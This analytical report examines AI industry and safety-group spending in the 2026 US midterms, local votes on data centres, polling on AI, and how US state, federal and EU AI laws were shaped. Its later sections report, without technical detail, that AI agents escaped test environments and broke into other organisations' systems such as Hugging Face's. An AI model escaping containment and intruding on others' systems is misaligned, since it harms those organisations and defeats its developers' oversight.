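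Two populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly spend against candidates they consider too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance raises money from people who work in AI and from teachers' and professors' unions. Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says both groups object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself, and want politicians to see the industry's money as a liability.

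Published totals differ because they include different spending. Gage's figure of $72.3 million, which runs up to 6 November, covers independent expenditures, the spending for or against particular candidates that super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission. Stan gives $79 million, from a different tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a headline figure of $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

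It is also unclear how much money Leading the Future had available. By spring 2026 it claimed to have raised $140 million but had reported just over $75 million. Unpaid pledges may explain some of the difference.

The AI industry's critics spent more on candidates than its supporters did. By Gage's count, safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million and pro-industry committees spent $27.9 million. This complicates PauseAI's argument that only large numbers of organised citizens can match the industry's money, because rich donors matched it in 2026. However, many of those donors worked in the same industry and could lose interest or change their minds.

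### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two big networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Stan says Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg puts the total from pro-safety super PACs at $19 million, which probably includes spending by allied committees.

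Bores lost on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, got 39% of the vote with the help of $10 million from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He told both sets of donors that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, also supports AI regulation. Public First, which backed the losing candidate, spent about twice as much as its rival. The result doesn't show what voters think about AI, because the two leading candidates largely agreed on it and Lasher was already the favourite.

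The networks may have cared more about influencing other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Legislators might learn from the Bores race that an AI bill will bring $8 million of attack advertisements, or that it will bring twice that in support.

After New York, the networks mostly stayed out of close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. If the observers were right, public anger had weakened the industry's influence before anyone voted in November.

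But super PACs have another reason to prefer safe seats. Small donations to candidates who are certain to win reward friendly politicians and make a network look powerful. White reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future followed the same model, so it might have concentrated on safe seats even if AI had been popular with voters.

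### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The results Gage reports for the AI networks look at first like a victory for the industry's critics.

| Network | What it wants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
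| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Four prominent Democrats won; four of five prominent Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI money a political liability | Every candidate they targeted in the general election lost |

Leading the Future's biggest defeat was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data centre than about living costs. The network spent $3.2 million supporting Graham according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and says 2028 will be the real test.

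Gage credits the populists with 11 wins from 11 races. This counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both committees opposed him, so they had ten targets, nine of them Republicans.

### The local votes on data centres

Some people in ten states could vote directly on local data centre measures. Developers lost 40 of 41 contests, by the most widely reported count. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures, of which developers lost 46.

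Most results weren't close. In Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the council's decision to rezone 546 acres for a data centre. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed months before the election, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning.

These places weren't a random sample, because a measure often reached the ballot only after opponents had organised, but many other towns would probably have voted the same way. NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 62% of Republicans in the CBS poll. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes.

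The wording of a measure made a large difference. The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes that asked whether residents wanted data centres and 79% in votes on specific projects, but only 51% in votes on general planning procedures that didn't mention data centres. The industry's one victory was in a procedural vote in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

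New Jersey voters were also more opposed to data centres closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, they split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

### Did voters punish the industry?

Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, calls data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" three of the biggest losers of the midterms. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races, according to an analysis he cites. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, reports that Paige Cognetti, a candidate in Pennsylvania, compared data centres to the big companies that had once "left us with their mess to clean up". She went on to unseat Rob Bresnahan. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and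 Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

However, Republicans lost almost everywhere. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) surveyed 3,000 people who had voted and found that the cost of living motivated them most, though healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. Most voters were exasperated with Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). A committee that targeted nine Republicans could therefore have had a nearly perfect record without changing any votes.

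A House race in Florida supports this explanation. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. He beat the Republican, Scott Singer, who was backed by Public First, which wants binding rules. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is the only one of the populists' targets whose defeat can't be explained by a national swing to the Democrats.

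Newsweek tried to measure the punishment by rating members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. When it published its results on 4 November, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. The article doesn't give the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats, so the figures don't show whether boosters were more likely to lose.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. For them, at least, the issue didn't outweigh party loyalty, which limits how much data centres can have mattered in the elections.

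The other comes from the libertarian magazine Reason, which argues that this was a data centre election after all. It concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It says this is because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so attacking the centres no longer set a Democrat apart. The Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, grew more sceptical of data centres during the campaign and still lost. Democrats may also have used these advertisements mainly in difficult districts, where they would have done worse with any message.

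The climate group Climate Power cites more favourable evidence. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that conclusion, and Democrats may have led on the issue just because voters generally preferred them that year.

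A better test would pair similar districts whose Republican candidates had different records on AI, and compare how far the Republican vote fell in each since the previous election. The local votes are good evidence that people will reject a data centre. Without such a test, though, the congressional results are only weak evidence that they will reject a politician for supporting one.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

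In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked a different question in its post-election survey: what drove people's vote. AI came last, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm. Commentators have used the first figure to call 2026 the AI election and the second to say that hardly anyone cared about the issue.

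| Survey | What voters had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% crucial or major (23% crucial) |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, one half of the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced them | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, the other half | Whether those positions influenced them at all, and only then how much | 33% reported an influence |
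| TrueDot, most important issue | The one issue that mattered most | 3% chose data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |

NBC let voters call any number of issues major. AI and data centres, at 56%, were well behind government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%) and the war in Iran (74%). Cygnal's question recorded what mattered most. A voter who is furious about corruption, worried about grocery prices and annoyed by a data centre that she thinks has raised her electricity bill would count towards NBC's 56%, but a pollster who allowed her only one answer would probably record corruption or prices. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, while Buchanan's 1% was for AI.

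TrueDot's experiment shows how much question wording matters. In late October, the firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half directly how much data centres had influenced their vote, which encourages people to report some influence. It first let the other half say that data centres hadn't influenced them at all, and many did. That change alone lowered the result by 24 percentage points. OpenAI paid for the survey and benefits from a low number, but its interest can't easily explain a difference between two random halves of the same sample.

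Questions that force a choice measure salience better, but they may still understate the effect of data centres. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, which 23% named. A voter with that worry could reasonably answer "the cost of living" when asked to name one issue. Lundry concludes that the 2026 election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue people could see and vote against.

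None of these surveys measures how many people would have voted differently if the candidates' positions on AI had been reversed, which is what a politician most needs to know. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A member of Congress who votes for AI rules therefore has little to fear from most voters, but she may also have little to fear from doing nothing, a problem climate advocates have faced for years.

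### Whether anger about data centres helps or displaces AI safety

Supporters and opponents of a mass movement disagree most sharply about how present grievances will affect policy on catastrophic AI risk. A campaign against a data centre could bring people into a wider movement that also demands safety testing, or it could use up the public's attention and the legislature's time without making any model safer.

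Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres are "symptoms" of one problem, a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. He told Transformer that people care most about what they feel now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. On this view, someone who sees companies ignore her town in a fight over a data centre will find it easy to believe that they are also risking her life.

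John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the general public, calls these issues "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a data centre is going up behind the school. Sherman would start with whatever already worries them. He and McCoy also think safety advocates have little choice. McCoy argues that Congress will write AI laws anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what those laws contain. Extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns, so a coalition could hardly lower its rank.

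But a cause that ranks last is the easiest for its partners to give up, which is Leicht's main worry about an alliance with more popular causes. A legislator who can satisfy angry voters by banning data centres has less reason to take on a difficult law about testing models. The populist committees' own aims increase the risk. If the problem is who controls AI, breaking up OpenAI or taxing its profits might solve it, but the models could remain just as dangerous.

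Anger at an industry doesn't reliably produce a law, either. After the 2016 election, politicians argued about social media for years but passed no meaningful federal regulation and left the matter mostly to judges and juries, according to a column by the writer Casey Newton, summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that grievances about data centres don't easily carry over to AI development itself. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 40% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home and 29% supported one. Yet 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. This is discouraging for PauseAI but less so for people who want testing rules, because the more popular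 option included work on regulations.

The local votes are also a warning for supporters of testing rules. Voters strongly supported stopping a building they could picture but split almost evenly on procedures. Much of AI safety policy consists of procedures, such as audits, outside evaluation and incident reports. Harwood voters rejected an independent review, roughly what safety advocates want for AI models. The Harwood measure mentioned neither AI nor data centres, and only 430 people voted, so the comparison is limited. It still suggests that campaigners would have to explain what a testing law is meant to prevent.

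Other evidence is more encouraging for an alliance. In TrueDot's survey, 15% named harms from AI as their main worry about data centres, the same share as named strain on the electricity grid and more than named water use. Persily thinks broader anxieties about AI, made worse by warnings from AI executives, shaped how people saw data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard voters complain that "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. These voters were objecting to more than their electricity bills, although they weren't describing a rogue superintelligence.

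These are impressions and single questions, however, and nobody has followed the same people over time to see whether a fight over a data centre made them more interested in catastrophic risk. Research on headlines found that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from immediate harms, but Leicht fears the opposite. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by surveying the same residents before and after a local vote on a data centre, asking each time whether they would support safety testing of AI models.

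Restrictions on data centres might also slow AI development directly, whatever voters intended. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). If developers couldn't quickly build elsewhere, safety researchers might gain some time. But a shortage of computers wouldn't make companies test their models, and they could still train more capable ones on the computers they already have.

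The elections may help AI safety most through the people who won. Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes outside certain local contests, but he considers strong AI legislation much more likely now. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was supported by Public First, is a new member of Congress. His San Francisco district would almost certainly have elected a Democrat anyway, but perhaps not one who had already written a law on frontier models. Lasher's promise to pursue the same rules as Bores is another example. Climate research supports this view, since the party in power often affects policy more than small shifts in opinion do.

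If so, voters angry about prices and corruption may have unintentionally given safety advocates an opportunity. Hashim expects a bill on frontier models to pass in early 2027, and thinks Trump might even sign it. Those who agree with McCoy would expect anger over data centres to strengthen the bill, while those who agree with Leicht would expect legislators to fill it with promises about electricity costs and jobs and leave out the testing that might catch a dangerous model.

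## What has moved AI law so far

The new Congress may pass a federal AI law in 2027, but state governments, the president and the European Union have been making decisions about AI since 2024. For some of these decisions, reporters recorded who asked for what and which provisions changed afterwards. Their accounts are better evidence of what changed AI policy than the midterm results are.

### California's veto and second attempt

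California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers to have safety plans, undergo audits, and be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. Industry lobbying probably mattered, but experts also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it.

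Newsom then asked Li and other academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and Scott Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it that September. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The bill passed only after lobbyists for OpenAI and other companies gave substantial input, according to *Who Will Side With the People Over the 'Architects of AI'?*, a Common Dreams opinion column critical of the industry. Insiders on both sides therefore shaped SB 53 much more than any public campaign did.

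In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 provides for state-designated independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse points out in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither contains a kill switch. California has slowly enacted part of what Newsom vetoed, but without the most demanding provision.

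### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to use their tax and spending bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the conservative-leaning R Street Institute had proposed the idea the year before.

The moratorium was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Most companies let trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce lobby for them. They argued that fifty sets of rules would confuse developers and help China. Senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, publicly agreed.

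Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had to fit the moratorium into a budget bill. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions unrelated to the budget. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal money for broadband and AI. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The bill provided $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme.

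The moratorium's opponents already included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Trade unions, religious organisations and more than a hundred groups concerned with consumers or children also asked Congress to drop it. So did the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank with close ties to many Republicans.

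No Democrat supported the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators. By 25 June, at least four had told Bloomberg that they had reservations about the moratorium, so its passage was already in doubt before the best-known part of the campaign against it began.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's loudest Republican critic. Her state, home to the country music industry, had passed a law against using AI to imitate musicians without permission. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years. It exempted laws on issues such as child sexual abuse material and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Advocacy groups quickly objected that a loophole would still defeat Tennessee's protections for children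 and artists.

On Monday 30 June, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis spent hours attacking the deal on Bannon's podcast. They called it an "AI amnesty" and urged listeners to call their senators. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people contacted senators a total of 9,000 times. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that the two men also privately offered Blackburn their support if she backed out, and that Davis texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

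Blackburn withdrew that night and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate agreed, 99 to 1, shortly after four in the morning. Cruz voted to remove his own moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The size of the majority is misleading, because once a provision is certain to lose, its supporters have little reason to vote for it. The contest was over a few Republicans, above all Blackburn. According to StateScoop, her only explanation for changing her mind was a public statement about protecting people from AI abuses. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* links the change to angry messages from Bannon and others. But governors, children's groups and musicians wanted the same thing, so it is impossible to say whose influence was decisive.

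The telephone campaign was also fairly small. If listeners had spread their 9,000 contacts evenly, each senator would have received about 90. Davis supplied the figure and had an incentive to make it sound impressive. A senator who already has doubts might still take 90 calls from her own party's voters seriously.

Leicht adds that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. This supports his argument that legislators responded because the opposition looked spontaneous, although Bannon and Davis had plainly organised the calls. The campaign relied on an audience Bannon had built over years for other purposes, which supports Alex McCoy's advice to ally with existing constituencies. Davis also worked directly with policymakers and mobilised public pressure on the same day.

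The AI industry's critics also had an advantage in 2025 because they only had to block a proposal. The same advantage helped companies that expected to lose from the climate bill in 2010, whose lobbying Meng and Rode found more effective than that of the expected winners. The moratorium vote is therefore good evidence that public pressure can stop an unpopular proposal, but weaker evidence that it can pass a law.

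### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, so the industry had six months to persuade Hochul alone, in negotiations that few voters had any reason to follow.

The venture capitalist Ron Conway wanted a veto, and the trade group Tech:NYC wanted a weaker bill. According to a Common Dreams column, both held fundraisers for Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. The column also reports that watchdog groups accused her of replacing the toughest rules with language written by technology lobbyists. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, as its first political target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought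 this mainly helped Bores by making him better known.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
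| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Oversight | State attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

Hochul removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only provision that could have kept a model off the market. The maximum fines fell by 90%. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a $1 million fine may be less of a deterrent than the bad publicity.

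The bill's sponsors kept some important provisions. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, and the new office gives the state a permanent staff to read the reports. The allegation about lobbyists needs qualifying, because much of the replacement text followed SB 53. Hochul could reasonably argue that companies would find it easier to obey similar rules in two large states. But companies had helped shape the California law too, so copying it gave them much of what they wanted.

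Industry lobbying explains the lower fines and the lack of a ban better than public opinion does, since voters weren't asking for either. But a fundraiser doesn't prove that a donor bought a change, and an opinion column is weak evidence of what happened in private. Public support may explain why Hochul signed a bill at all. Days earlier, Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, which would have given her an excuse for a veto.

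Illinois then went further than New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement resembles one that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. States seem to borrow from one another's bills, including those that failed.

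### The return of preemption

Despite the 99–1 vote, Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to block enforcement of state AI laws by November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress didn't agree, and in December Trump issued an executive order, which needed no vote. The order told officials to list objectionable state laws for the attorney general to challenge. It also said that states with such laws could lose broadband funding, reviving the threat that had made Cruz's proposal so unpopular.

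An executive order is weaker than a statute because only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law. The AI industry therefore kept asking Congress for a single national framework, which was also the main aim of its election spending, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill. It would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and, in return, require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also face audits twice a year.

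House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

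Within a year, the proposed ban on state laws shrank from ten years with no federal safety rules to three years with audits. The defeat of the moratorium probably contributed more to this change than any argument about audits, because it showed sponsors that they couldn't win preemption without offering something in return. The draft left safety advocates with a difficult choice, since its federal audits would have covered the whole country, but accepting them would have meant giving up states' power to go further.

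### The executive order of June 2026

Trump then seemed to change direction. In June 2026 he issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

Trump's own supporters had put public pressure on him. In May, Bannon and more than 60 allies sent a letter urging him to have the government vet powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). But most of the White House still favoured light regulation, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from giving the government power to approve models. The order was closer to the officials' position than to the letter's. Leicht's account of worried banks contacting the Treasury about Anthropic's Mythos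 model also suggests that the order was mainly caused by a demonstration of what AI could do, passed on by insiders with good access. Bannon's letter may have made the order politically easier.

The government's next actions gave companies less choice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI later limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, in practice, companies now need government permission to release models. If so, officials created one of the strongest controls on frontier AI in the United States by using an old law, without a vote in Congress.

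The framework is also an example of quiet politics. In August the White House outlined it to a handful of technology companies but not to the public. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, LaCasse reports. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests are strict, and a later president could drop them without repealing anything.

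### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but not how much of it concerns AI. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. In Brussels, technology companies and their associations declared annual lobbying spending of about €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. These totals are a poor measure of influence because they include lobbying on privacy, competition and taxes, and leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and the super PACs.

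Companies' requests have changed more than the totals suggest. In May 2025, Sam Altman was among the technology leaders who welcomed the idea of a moratorium on state laws, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. By September 2026, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices asking for "foundational AI safety legislation". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted mandatory national requirements and would support state laws that strengthened AI safety. OpenAI may have become more worried after its system broke into Hugging Face. A company that expects regulation also has good reason to help write it, and a national standard could still replace stricter state laws.

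The EU passed its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, before most of this lobbying. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Lobbying was one cause of the delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, European governments feared falling behind the United States and China, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules.

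The delay matters less for catastrophic risk because the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, were not postponed in the same way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The industry won more time on hiring software and medical devices, where many European companies faced costs, than on frontier models, where only a few did.

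### When governments ask the public

Governments also invite the public to comment on AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three such consultations: an American one on models whose weights anyone can download, a Colombian one on a national AI plan, and an Australian one on responsible AI. It lists who responded, checks how officials publicised each consultation, and looks for evidence that the comments changed anything.

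| Country | Responses | Time allowed | What the government did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | About five weeks | Published a report that didn't show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia | 73 | Nine days | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure |
| Australia | 510 | About nine weeks | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group |

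Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Few people took part, and in Colombia more than half of the participants were academics. One Colombian respondent had trouble finding the draft plan.

Their verdict is harsh on Australia. They report that officials there matched public concerns to specific measures and created the expert group partly because respondents had asked for specialised oversight. Responsiveness is also hard to judge when people disagree. In the United States, anonymous commenters strongly supported open models, and the government decided in its report not to restrict them for the time being. Officials may have listened to the commenters or may simply have agreed with them. Either way, safety advocates can't assume that more public comments would favour stricter rules.

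*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how American agencies respond to public comments and finds mixed results. Some show that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have the most influence. But William Love's analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect a rule in court. Former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations, but mass campaigns of identical comments appear to have little effect.

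Tran and colleagues then studied 40 federal consultations related to AI. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing duplicates, supporting documents and more than 10,000 comments under two pages long, most of them from individuals. Comments from civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and university comments cited about 2.4 times as many. This is evidence, at least in this setting, against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The study did not measure whether officials acted on the comments.

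Companies have other ways to be heard. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Detailed comments are therefore worth writing for experts outside the industry, but they don't replace testifying at a hearing. A mass movement's form letters are probably better sent to elected legislators than to agencies.

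### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

Many advocates on both sides expect a shock to achieve what letters and briefings have not. The political scientist Thomas Birkland describes a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials can't manage the issue quietly. Groups that want change use the event as proof that existing policy has failed. In John Kingdon's related theory, a law becomes possible when attention to a problem coincides with a ready proposal and a favourable political mood. Krznaric's theory is similar but adds a disruptive movement.

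Anthony Downs explained why the opportunity may be short. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist described five stages in public attention to a problem:

1. Experts are worried, but most people haven't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem.
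4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though organisations and laws created during the second stage may survive.

Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many others, and stop being exciting. Frontier AI risk fits the first two conditions fairly well. Few people so far have been hurt by a model that escaped its developer's control, and more than a billion people use AI. Whether the public loses interest in the risk depends partly on how often something goes wrong.

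The incidents of 2026 are a partial test. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, most prominently Hugging Face's in July. Nobody died, and most people noticed no disruption, so these were weak focusing events compared with an oil spill or an explosion. They mattered because of what a more capable system might do.

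Policymakers paid attention. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in as part of a planned Senate investigation and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Cruz and the Republican Senate leader, John Thune. Republican John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that even Kennedy considered a broader AI law impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them.

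News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that by the end of September, the only measure Congress still seemed likely to pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs. The Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting, ordered in October, is a more direct response. In Europe, the Commission asked both companies how they contained their models and was planning formal investigations as early as December, according to Reuters. Some lawyers think the AI Act may not cover such tests because it exempts research, which would be the kind of gap a focusing event can expose.

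California legislators introduced the two auditing bills in early 2025, before OpenAI's disclosure, and Newsom signed them less than two months after it. The incident therefore did not prompt the bills, though it may have made them easier to sign. If it made signing easier, having bills ready mattered as much as the shock, as Kingdon would expect.

The effects of the break-ins are also hard to separate from those of the events that followed. People close to the Klobuchar negotiations said the main motive for the bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that a race to build self-improving AI could cause human extinction. Amodei called for slower development the same month. Insiders' warnings may therefore have turned a technical failure into a political problem, with little help from organised protesters.

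Five months is too short to conclude that the theory of focusing events has failed, since the ozone treaty came two years after scientists found the hole. There is also no clear evidence yet of the decline in interest that Downs predicted. Many voters still told pollsters in November that AI and data centres mattered to them, but interest in escaped models might fade while rising electricity bills sustain interest in data centres.

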